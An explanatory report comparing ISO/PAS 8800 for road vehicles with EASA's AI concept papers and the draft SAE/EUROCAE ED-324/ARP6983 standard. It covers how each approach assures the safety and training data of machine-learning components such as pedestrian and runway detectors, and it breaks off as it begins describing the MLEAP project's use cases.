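# Machine-learning safety assurance in cars and aircraft: ISO/PAS 8800 compared with EASA's guidance and the SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 standard

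## What are these documents, and why did each industry need them?

Safety assurance means gathering enough evidence, before a product goes into service, to justify trusting it with people's lives. Carmakers and aircraft makers have done this for software for decades, under written standards. Those standards are hard to apply to machine learning because a learned model's behavior comes from an algorithm that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of example data, rather than from a written description of how it should behave. Both industries now want to use such models in functions that can kill people if they fail, such as spotting pedestrians or guiding an aircraft to a runway.

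The car industry's document is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. In aviation, the regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has issued concept papers setting out what it expects from companies that seek approval for a system containing AI. Two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, are jointly writing an industry standard that is intended to fit with EASA's guidance. Its name, ED-324/ARP6983, combines a number from each body.

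### The traceability problem

In conventional aircraft software, engineers start from what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for a system and then for its software, and only then write code. They can trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. If a reviewer finds a line that traces to no requirement, someone must justify or delete it. Engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches suggests that a requirement or test is missing, or that the code shouldn't be there.

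A neural network breaks this chain at the bottom. Its weights, the parameters set during training, can number in the millions, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian at 50 metres". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes the problems for manufacturers. Coverage loses its meaning because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%. Requirements are harder to state because much of the intended behaviour is implicit in the training data. Engineers also train the model on powerful computers and then run it on small embedded ones, and subtle differences can arise between the two.

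The main trouble is that a network's responses come from correlations that training found in the data, not from reasons written by a person. Descriptions of the field sometimes suggest that the main trouble is randomness. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page that sets out the joint committee's remit, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, and they seem to be right about the models in question here, because a network whose weights no longer change will respond consistently to similar inputs.

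The committee, known as SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, put its worries on record in April 2021 in a 61-page statement of concerns, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), to give the SAE edition its title, checked the existing standards for airborne and ground systems against a typical machine-learning project. A later slide deck, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), boils the findings down to three gaps:

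- Conventional engineering works from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models. Machine learning works from data.
- People design conventional software and hardware for other people to explain and audit. The design of a trained model is too complex for a person to understand directly.
- Conventional source code traces to functional requirements. In a learned model the machine develops the low-level design, and that design does not trace directly to what the function is for.

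Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the document's conclusion to be that existing aeronautical standards are inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues read the same document more mildly, as finding that the traditional methods are not enough on their own. The milder reading fits what the committee did next, which was to leave the standards for whole systems unchanged and begin writing new guidance for the part that contains the learned model.

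### What the older standards cover

Car safety standards divide the subject by the cause of harm. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed processor or a programming error that releases the brakes. It grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well the driver or others could control the outcome. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in specification or performance that can cause harm when nothing has broken. An example is a detector that misses a pedestrian in a dark coat even though the camera and computer work perfectly.

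The scope of ISO 21448 therefore already included the most typical failure of a learned model, but the car industry lacked a full method for dealing with it. The standard also applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, which excludes systems such as ISO's example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

Aviation instead divides its standards by layer. ARP4754 (ED-79 in Europe) covers the development of aircraft systems, DO-178C (ED-12C) the software inside them, and DO-254 (ED-80) the electronic hardware. A development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorously engineers must develop each item. The level depends on the worst effect the item's failure could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The traceability problem is most severe in the software layer, where DO-178C assumes that people derived the code from requirements.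 SAE International and EUROCAE therefore place their new standard beneath ARP4754 and alongside DO-178C and DO-254, which continue to apply to ordinary software and hardware.

### ISO/PAS 8800

The car industry's document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which runs to 172 pages. ISO's working group on safety and AI (ISO/TC 22/SC 32/WG 14) is responsible for it. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard because it requires less consensus. The document applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers roadside or cloud-based AI only where that AI interacts with the vehicle, and does not cover how to develop such systems. It focuses on machine learning in general and gives no details of particular methods such as deep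 neural networks.

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. The new material includes a causal model of how errors arise in AI systems, a reference life cycle and a method for deriving safety requirements for a model. An annex analyses where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning, much as the aviation committee's statement of concerns did for aviation standards. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for some AI technologies without this extra work.

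That introduction sets two limits that matter for the comparison with aviation. First, hazard analysis is out of scope, so the hazards and their ASILs come from the engineering of the whole vehicle under the older standards. Second, ISO concedes that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for anyone to specify in detail what makes the remaining risk acceptably low. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that links a safety claim to evidence through stated reasoning and assumptions, and the specification provides principles for doing so.

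### EASA's roadmap and concept papers

EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and followed it in December 2021 with a concept paper on AI that assists people. Roadmap 2.0, the current plan, came out in May 2023. It is a strategy document, and the technical expectations are in the concept papers that implement it. The main one for this report is Issue 02, a 283-page document from March 2024 that covers air traffic management, maintenance, training and aerodromes as well as cockpits.

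In Issue 02, EASA proposes extending conventional development assurance with learning assurance, which means planned, systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that errors in a data-driven learning process have been found and corrected. The trained model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, work on data it has not seen and remain robust. Issue 02 organises this work into a W-shaped process. It covers supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in depth, begins to cover unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for later.

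The paper also sorts applications into AI levels, according to how the human and the machine share authority:

- **Level 1** assists people. The system may augment what they perceive (1A) or support their choice of action (1B), but the human makes the decisions and carries out every action.
- **Level 2** is teaming, split into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). The system can select and carry out actions by itself, while the human keeps full oversight and can override it at any time.
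- **Level 3** is advanced automation. The system has full authority, with a human monitoring remotely (3A) or with no end user involved (3B).

Issue 02 gives guidance for only the first two levels. In a later summary, presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) adds a Level 0 for systems that process information without a link to a decision.

None of this is binding by itself. EASA states that Issue 02 is not definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. But EASA can still apply the paper's objectives to an individual certification project. According to the foreword of Roadmap 2.0, it was already doing so through special conditions, the requirements it writes for a design with features that the ordinary rules do not address.

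Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that it would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit logic and knowledge) and Level 3 AI, including operations with no human end user present.

### ED-324/ARP6983

The joint committee was formed in 2019 and has members from industry, aviation authorities and universities. Its standard has a narrower scope than EASA's papers. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described a draft first issue that covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems, but only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service. The draft leaves out human factors and information security, which EASA's Issue 02 covers. Like EASA, the committee excludes learned components from the two strictest DALs for now. The unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent,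 which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run.

The two aviation efforts depend on each other. Issue 02 states objectives, and EASA looks to industry standards, including the SAE/EUROCAE draft, to help complete the accepted ways of meeting them. SAE Update (2024) reported that the committee had seen work mapping EASA's objectives onto those of the draft, and that EASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and Brazil's aviation agency all had liaisons to the committee. The draft has since changed from an aerospace standard (AS in SAE's numbering) to a recommended practice (ARP), which is a softer category. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, an earlier article on the life cycle at the core of the draft, called it AS6983.

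### Where the documents stand in December 2026

ED-324/ARP6983 still appears to be unpublished. SAE's first ballot on the draft closed in April 2025 and drew roughly 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments from 1 August until mid-September. The committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication that June, but EUROCAE's June 2026 annual report (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. In late October EUROCAE listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and no publication notice seems to have followed. The companion report on use cases has been delayed further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027. Any account of what ED-324/ARP6983 requires is therefore provisional, especially one based on the August 2025 draft, which still faced another ballot.

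Issue 03 is not final either. Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and on 5 December EASA still labelled the text "Proposed Issue 3". It is the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0. In November 2025, EASA began turning the guidance into rules with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments on that proposal.

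ISO lists ISO/PAS 8800 at stage 90.92, which means "to be revised" in its *stage codes*. Serbia's national catalogue, which reproduces the ISO record, dates the decision to 10 February 2026 and marks an earlier plan for a two-part PAS as abandoned. The replacement will be a series of full International Standards, ISO 8800, whose first two projects entered the work programme on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define vocabulary and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts will refine for methods such as machine learning. Drafting has only just begun, so the 2024 specification remains the text that carmakers can use. Since June the working group has also been preparing two technical reports, one on applying the specification to automotive use cases, listed by ISO (2026),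 and the other ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026).

| Document | Issuer | Scope | Standing, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | AI in safety-related systems of road vehicles | Published December 2024; revision under way as ISO 8800 |
| AI Roadmap 2.0 | EASA | Strategy for AI in aviation | Published May 2023 |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | EASA | Machine learning, AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024; non-binding |
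| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | EASA | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, Level 3 | Comments closed August 2026; not final |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | EUROCAE and SAE | Supervised learning in aircraft and air traffic systems | Draft; target 31 December 2026 |

### Levels and grades that are easy to confuse

An EASA AI level describes the human's role and a DAL describes how bad a failure could be, so a system can be high on one and low on the other. A fully autonomous system that dimmed the cabin lights would be Level 3 but probably need only a low DAL, whereas a system that only advises a pilot could need a high DAL if the pilot had no other information to rely on. In practice, developers have started with systems that are low on both. Collins Aerospace chose a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes as a trial with the US regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that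 it was graded DAL D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot stays in the loop.

Cars have another scale, the levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5 and record how much of the driving the vehicle does. These levels do not match EASA's. A car at driving automation Level 3 drives itself in certain conditions but needs a person ready to take over on request, while EASA's Level 3 extends to systems with no end user, which is closer to driving automation Levels 4 and 5. The letter grades run in opposite directions, with D the strictest ASIL and A the strictest DAL. Reversing the letters does not convert one into the other, because an ASIL takes account of how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can control it, while a DAL starts from the worst effect of the failure.

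## How does each approach show that a trained model is safe enough?

In both industries, engineers first assess the whole aircraft or vehicle and set safety requirements for its learned part. EASA's guidance then gives the developer a list of objectives to meet, while ISO/PAS 8800 calls for the developer to argue that the model is safe. The two approaches partly overlap, because each document also contains some of the other's method.

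### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side runs up from tests of the parts to tests of the whole. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA's W as this V with a second one added for learning. In the added part, data management and training replace design and coding. The developer also verifies the model twice, first as trained and then as converted for the aircraft's hardware. EASA divides the work into coded objectives:

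| Stage | Main objectives | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 | Plan the process, set requirements for the learned component and check them |
| Data management | DM-01 to DM-07 | Collect, label, prepare, divide and check the data |
| Preparing to train | LM-01 to LM-04 | Describe the model, set targets for training and state how far performance could drop on new data |
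| Training | LM-05 to LM-07 | Record the results and show that training is reproducible |
| Verifying the trained model | LM-08 to LM-15 | Test performance on held-back data, stability and robustness |
| Implementation | IMP-01 to IMP-05 | Convert the model and build it into software or hardware |
| Verifying the converted model | IMP-06 to IMP-11 | Show that conversion did no harm and repeat the main tests |
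| Closing checks | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12, DA-10 | Confirm that the verification was complete and that the component meets its requirements |

The first stage links the model's operating conditions and requirements to those of the aircraft. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system must work and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those in which the learned component must work, whereas carmakers use ODD for the whole driving system. EASA's ODD can be narrower than the operational domain, for instance because the model performs poorly in some weather. It can also include conditions that matter only to the model, such as the contrast of a camera image. Training and data work produce further requirements, some of which may not derive from any higher-level requirement. Developers must pass these to the safety assessors, who check their effect.

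LM-04 is probably the hardest objective to meet. It asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds. A model can do well on its training data and worse on new data, and the difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap. A bound takes this form:

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

In words, the probability that the gap is smaller than a tolerance ε is greater than 1 − δ. One classic bound that EASA quotes depends on the number of training examples, N, and on the VC dimension, d, which measures how complicated a pattern that type of model can fit:

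gap < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N]

The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a more complex model, and for neural networks it is usually too loose to be useful. With d at one million and N at ten million, the formula gives a gap of about 0.55. A model with a 1% error rate in training could then be wrong more than half the time in service without violating the bound. EASA acknowledges the problem and, for now, points to bounds that come from a large separate test set and do not depend on the model's complexity.

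Verifying the trained model involves more than measuring its average performance. LM-12 covers stability, so small disturbances such as sensor noise should not upset the output anywhere in the ODD. LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions and calls for tests in fog or snow, tests on inputs unlike the training data, and "adversarial" tests, which try to make the model fail rather than check a requirement. Mathematical proofs could help here, though EASA notes that they seem limited to local evaluations for now. If the tests expose a weakness, the developer revisits the data or the training settings. The next round may then need a new test set, because the team has learned from the old one.

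Once a model passes, developers must move it from the training computers to the aircraft. They freeze its weights, remove the parts used only for training and may change the number format to suit a smaller processor. They decide in advance how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the original's, then repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests. Existing guidance covers conventional software and several kinds of chip, but EASA expects to need new guidance for graphics processors.

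The closing checks serve a similar purpose to structural coverage in ordinary software. Because coverage of the network itself is uninformative, EASA asks for coverage of the operating conditions, including performance results across all pairs of ODD parameters, such as distance and weather. If the developer cannot fully meet the objectives for learning or explainability, extra protection can cover the remaining risk, such as a monitor that checks the model's output and switches to a conventional backup. EASA does not accept such protection to make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

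### How the objectives scale

In EASA's guidance, the AI level determines which objectives apply, and the assurance level determines how strictly. An objective may apply to every AI level that Issue 02 covers, only from 1B or 2A upwards, or only at 2B, so more objectives apply to systems with more authority. Depending on the DAL, the developer must meet an objective, must meet it with independence (people other than those who did the work verify it), or may choose whether to meet it. Moving a component from DAL D to DAL C can make more objectives mandatory, and the developer may have to go back and produce evidence that the earlier project did not.

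EASA will initially accept supervised models only up to DAL C and unsupervised models only at DAL D. It says that there is little operating experience with the guidance and that nobody yet has an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at the strictest levels. Designers can sometimes give an item a lower DAL because another, independent item backs it up, but EASA does not allow such reductions inside a learned component.

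### The machine learning constituent and the DAL C limit

The joint committee limits the problem by defining a machine learning constituent (MLC). In the August 2025 draft of ED-324/ARP6983, as SAE International and EUROCAE describe it, the MLC is the point where the new process takes over from conventional system development. An MLC can contain several hardware and software items, or it can be one part of a single item.

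The committee says that allowing only fixed models trained on labelled data limits risk, because it rules out online learning and restricts how developers can integrate the model. Developers must still carry out a functional hazard assessment, which determines what would happen if each function failed. They cannot use the document if the assessment shows that they need a level stricter than DAL C. Air traffic systems use different scales, with limits of AL 3 and SWAL 2. The committee says these limits guard against the uncertainties of a novel technology, and it plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue.

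EASA and the industry standard set the same upper limit on assurance level for aircraft, but not for air traffic systems. EASA excludes AL 3 and SWAL 2, even though its own table matches them with DAL C, which it accepts. A supplier of air traffic software at AL 3 could therefore follow the industry standard, once it is published, and still have software that EASA will not initially approve.

SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Their joint committee also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. A detector that misses a small share of runways can therefore count as correct if its requirements allow that share. Much then depends on whether the threshold is right, and testing the model against that threshold cannot show this.

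### Landing guidance through the W

EASA tried out its objectives on a visual landing system that the company Daedalean developed for small private aircraft flying in clear daylight. A neural network finds the runway and its corners in images from a camera on the nose. Conventional software then works out the aircraft's position and how far it has strayed from the planned descent path, and the pilot sees the guidance on a display. The system is AI Level 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting any action.

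The safety assessment found that the system could contribute to failure conditions up to "Hazardous", one step below catastrophic. The use case's metrics for runway detection are precision (the share of reported runways that are real), recall (the share of real runways that the network finds) and how well the box that the network draws overlaps the runway's true position. The operating parameters include altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and the ODD adds image brightness and contrast.

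The engineers checked the training by repeating it on varied subsets of the data and looking for similar performance each time. They wrote requirements for the distribution of errors over sequences of frames, and calculated how the network's errors would affect the aircraft's estimated position. They also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. These maps can reveal that a network relies on something incidental, such as an object beside the runway.

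EASA considers that the system can fully meet the learning and explainability objectives, so it needs no extra protection. However, the project did not write out the full requirements, and it ran the flight tests on uncertified hardware. The last part of the W-shaped process was therefore still only planned, and the move to certified hardware remains untested. EASA did not intend its use cases to be complete.

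On a large airliner, a hazardous failure condition like this one normally requires DAL B, which EASA will not initially accept for a learned component. Rules for light aircraft can allow a lower DAL for the same severity, but the use case does not specify a DAL. The system may therefore be acceptable on the small aircraft it serves but not on larger ones.

### ISO/PAS 8800's life cycle and causal model

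ISO organises its specification around a reference AI safety life cycle, set out in clause 7. The clauses that follow cover the assurance argument, safety requirements, the choice of technology and protective measures, data, testing, safety analysis, operation, and confidence in the software tools. The argument comes before the requirements, which suggests that a project should plan its argument early rather than write it at the end. Like EASA, ISO expects the work to be iterative, with each round reducing the risk further.

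The causal model in clause 6 of ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a problem inside the machine-learning model can lead to harm on the road. It groups root causes into classes and classifies errors by their impact on safety. ISO's scope statement lists three sources of unwanted vehicle behaviour: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors.

A camera-based pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking might miss a person in a dark coat at dusk because its training images contained few such people. The car would then fail to brake. This is a functional insufficiency. A damaged memory chip that corrupted the network's weights could cause the same failure, but that would be a hardware fault. The distinction matters because more varied training images or a radar might help with the dark coat, whereas the faulty chip calls for error detection in the hardware.

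### Deriving requirements for a pedestrian detector

ISO/PAS 8800 derives safety requirements for the AI system from the causal model. Clause 9 gives a general workflow and then covers the refinements that supervised learning needs: managing uncertainty, defining the input space, limiting faulty outputs, and choosing metrics and thresholds. The example below shows how this could work for the detector, with illustrative figures.

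The vehicle-level analysis identifies two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for no reason and be hit from behind. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. If the system takes half a second to react, the car covers another 7 metres first. The detector must therefore recognise a pedestrian in the car's path at least 19 metres away. This requirement is still conventional because it follows from the physics.

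The next steps are specific to machine learning. The developer has to specify which pedestrians and scenes the requirement covers, including children, wheelchair users, people partly hidden by parked cars, and light levels from noon to street lamps. Since no detector will find everyone, the requirement must also state tolerable rates of misses and false alarms. Making the detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

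A miss rate for single images would be misleading, because if the detector misses someone in one frame due to a dark coat, it will probably miss them in the next. Suppose it misses 10% of pedestrians in any one frame. It would miss the same person in five consecutive frames once in 100,000 times if the misses were independent, but the real figure could be much closer to one in ten. A useful requirement would therefore cover a whole encounter with a pedestrian, much as the landing project's requirements covered sequences of frames.

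### The assurance argument

The developer then has to argue that the evidence is good enough. Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the context of this argument, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. An annex gives an example structure, which is optional.

For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that its errors create no unreasonable risk in the conditions for which the car is designed. The developer could support this with evidence that the design controls each known cause of error. The evidence would include test results for each lighting condition, an analysis of the pedestrians the detector still misses, and tests of the complete braking system. The developer would also state the argument's assumptions, for example that the test streets resemble the streets where customers will drive.

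The contents list of ISO's August 2024 draft shows that its example used "assurance claim points". These mark places where a smaller argument is needed to justify confidence in the main one. The draft has one example each for an assumption, a step of reasoning and a piece of evidence. In the pedestrian case, the assumption about test streets would be an obvious place for such a point. If the company tested in southern Europe but sold cars in Norway, good test results alone would not support the top claim.

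### How far the contrast holds

The car industry, like aviation, has requirements as well as arguments. Clause 5 of ISO/PAS 8800 sets requirements for conformity, and every clause from 7 to 15 has its own general requirements and work products, the documents and results that a project must produce. A carmaker therefore cannot claim conformity with a persuasive argument alone. ISO does concede that it cannot set detailed requirements for AI, in a sentence that the published specification keeps unchanged from the August 2024 draft.

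In aviation, EASA's guidance leaves much to judgement and sets no universal threshold for accuracy or robustness. Developers define acceptable levels for their own use case and propose how they will meet each objective. They must also decide whether they have covered the learning and explainability objectives well enough or need an extra layer of protection, and justify that decision separately.

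The two approaches differ most in who connects the evidence to safety. EASA has decided in advance which kinds of evidence a developer needs at each level, and the developer shows that the project has met each objective. ISO also requires certain work, but the developer must state and defend why the project's evidence supports its particular safety claim. A checklist makes omissions easier to spot, though a developer could meet every objective without explaining why together they make the system safe. An argument makes that reasoning visible, but even a convincing one can rest on a false assumption.

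Daedalean's display shows an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the network has found, so the pilot can judge whether the guidance is reliable. EASA counts this towards an explainability objective. A car-style assurance argument would include the explicit assumption that the pilot will notice misplaced corners in time, and that assumption would need its own evidence, perhaps from trials with pilots.

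EASA's method would give the pedestrian detector a more systematic list of tests, but the detector would probably exceed EASA's limit on how severe a failure can be. A missed pedestrian can mean a death, which aviation usually classes as at least hazardous. ISO's scope statement sets no comparable limit by ASIL, so carmakers can use its specification for functions whose aviation equivalents EASA is not yet ready to accept. Safety then depends more on the quality of each argument.

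### Where the risk targets come from

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the vehicle's risk targets have already been broken down to the AI component. It does assume this, because ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards or to those for specific applications, such as ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving. This division of labour is deliberate and prevents two standards from assessing the same hazard differently.

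Even so, the objection points to a real difficulty. An ASIL specifies how rigorously engineers must develop a function, but not how many pedestrians a detector may miss. Suppose a carmaker will tolerate one collision from a missed pedestrian per 100 million hours of driving. Suppose also that a pedestrian creates an emergency once every 100,000 hours, and that the driver fails to brake in one emergency out of ten. The detector may then miss one pedestrian in 100. If drivers come to rely on the system and fail to brake half the time, the same target allows only one miss in 500, which is a requirement five times stricter for the same model.

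Aviation has the same dependence. EASA's objective DA-02 starts from requirements already allocated from the wider system to the learned component, and the committee also leaves the functional hazard assessment outside the MLC. But EASA requires the developer to send measured performance back to the safety assessment, once for the trained model and again for the converted one. Safety engineers can then recalculate the risk using the model's measured error rate, though they still need a realistic estimate of how people behave when using the model.

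## What does each approach require of the data?

Under both ISO's and EASA's approaches, developers treat a dataset much like a component, with its own requirements and checks. Engineers can write a requirement that a detector must recognise a pedestrian 19 metres away, but they cannot describe everything a pedestrian might look like. The detector learns the rest from labelled training images. Leaving wheelchair users out of those images has much the same effect as leaving them out of a written requirement, but it is harder to notice because a reviewer has to spot what is missing from thousands of pictures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the resulting change in the car industry as a shift in safety focus from implementation to data and tools.

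### ISO/PAS 8800's dataset life cycle

Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 deals with data. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the dataset life cycle consists of safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Safety analysis takes up about six pages, more than any other step. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, explains that developers repeat this analysis during the requirements, design and implementation stages.

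The work starts from the input space, the range of inputs that the model must handle, which developers refine under clause 9.5.3. For a pedestrian detector, this would include street layouts, weather and light. Developers translate each of these conditions, and each safety requirement for the model, into requirements for the dataset. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) stress that engineers should be able to trace each safety requirement to the dataset requirements that support it, and each dataset requirement back to its purpose.

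Dataset safety analysis looks for shortcomings in the data that could lead to harm. ISO/PAS 8800 gives nine properties to check: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The Qualcomm paper on datasets discusses four established methods for finding the shortcomings. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data. For pedestrians in low sun, the team might find these problems:

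- **No:** the dataset has no images of people with the sun low behind them.
- **Less:** it has a few, but they all show adults on the same street.
- **Wrong:** it has plenty, but the annotators could not see some of the people in the glare and labelled the street as empty.

The wrong labels may be the most harmful, because they train the model to ignore people it should detect. A fault tree would start with a missed pedestrian and work back to the data. Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from a possible mistake, such as a labelling error. The fourth method, system-theoretic process analysis, looks for hazards that arise from interactions between parts of the system. The team turns any gaps it finds into new dataset requirements, such as a minimum number of encounters with pedestrians in low sun.

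During design, the team decides how much data to collect on real roads, how much to simulate and how much to create by altering existing images. It also chooses what to record about each image, such as the sun's position, which the team would need to count the low-sun images later. During implementation, the team collects, prepares and labels the data.

Verification then checks the dataset against its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. Examples from Abbaspour and colleagues show why developers need both. One requirement is for at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. Another allows up to 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. A dataset showing every pedestrian in full view would meet that requirement but would prepare a detector poorly for people stepping out from behind parked cars. In the paper's case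 study, validation adds simulated scenes with hazardous shadows, which experienced engineers know can confuse a detector. Maintenance continues after release, as roads and traffic change.

### EASA's data management objectives

EASA also starts with operating conditions. Under objective DA-03, developers define the parameters of the learned component's ODD, their ranges and any dependencies between them. They also identify unusual cases within the ODD, and outliers that the system must detect. Specialists then review the result for correctness and completeness.

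*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA does not specify how to define an ODD, and proposes a method. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. Two competent teams could therefore define different ODDs for one function. Developers judge a dataset's completeness against the ODD, so if nobody lists the sun's angle as a parameter, a dataset with no low sun can pass as complete. The car industry's input space has the same weakness, which is a good reason to have people outside the data team review the list of parameters.

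EASA's Objective DA-04 covers data quality requirements. These specify, among other things, the data's accuracy, resolution and origin, how annotators should label it, and how the developer will prevent corruption in storage or transmission. EASA starts from ED-76A, a standard for aeronautical data, and expects stricter requirements at higher assurance levels.

The data management objectives implement these requirements. Developers collect data that fits the ODD (DM-01) and check the labels (DM-02), including any from an outside supplier. They define and document how they clean and transform the data (DM-03 to DM-05), for instance whether they delete incomplete records or fill in the gaps. DM-06 requires three separate datasets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set to verify the result. "Validation"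 therefore means something different here from the validation step in ISO's life cycle.

DM-07 requires checks on the data throughout. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the examples in each. This soon becomes difficult as parameters are added, because five parameters with ten ranges each give 100,000 cells and a sixth gives a million. EASA accepts that assessing completeness takes several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement.

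Data is representative if the developer has sampled it independently and from the right distribution. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of altitude or image brightness in the dataset with the expected one. They are less useful for whole images, since nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway. EASA mentions one possible aid, a "distribution discriminator", which estimates how likely data is to belong to the expected distribution. Developers should set their criteria before choosing a technique, so that they do not choose a technique because it makes their data look good.

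For safety-related applications, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the training or validation set, though it might allow some overlap where criticality is low. Two consecutive frames of the same landing are nearly identical but count as different data points, so this rule alone would allow one in the training set and the other in the test set. Abbaspour and colleagues explicitly say that splitting such frames between training and test sets violates independence. They also cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public driving datasets whose training and test sets include the same places. When the researchers separated the sets by location, the measured performance of mapping models dropped significantly.

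ED-324/ARP6983 will use a similar ODD concept for the learned component, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. EASA expects the G-34/WG-114 committee's work to help refine EASA's data quality requirements, so some details in Issue 02 may change.

### A missing condition in each detector

The table below compares the main properties, using low sun as an example. The ISO column follows the two Qualcomm papers.

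| Property | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA Issue 02 | Problem for the pedestrian detector | Problem for the runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Covers the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances | Covers the ODD and the component's requirements | No images of people against a low sun | No approaches towards a low sun |
| Representativeness | A named safety property | Independent samples from the right distribution | Fewer low-sun images than customers' commutes would produce | Nearly all flights took place around midday |
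| Label accuracy | Accuracy and correctness are separate properties | Checks for errors from sensors, sampling, cleaning and annotation | Annotators miss a person in the glare | Annotators misplace runway corners in the glare |
| Independence | No leakage through shared sources or collection methods | No test data in the training or validation sets | One sunset drive supplies both training and test images | One evening approach supplies both |
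| Traceability | Two-way links between safety and dataset requirements | A clear path from each dataset back to its source | Nobody knows which safety requirement the low-sun images support | Nobody knows whether image processing removed the glare |

Developers can respond to a gap in the data by collecting more or by narrowing the conditions in which the model may operate. EASA's approach makes narrowing the conditions fairly practical for the runway detector. The developer could exclude low sun from the component's ODD and monitor for it in flight, and the pilot would land without the detector's guidance when the sun was low. Excluding low sun would be less attractive for emergency braking, because the car would lose its protection just when drivers also struggle to see.

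### What MLEAP tested

EASA left much of the question of how to demonstrate these properties to a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). In *The research objectives and expected outcome*, the agency asked for methods and tools that would provide "guarantees" on generalisation and on the completeness and representativeness of data. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project from May 2022 to May 2024.

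The final report, MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three use cases:

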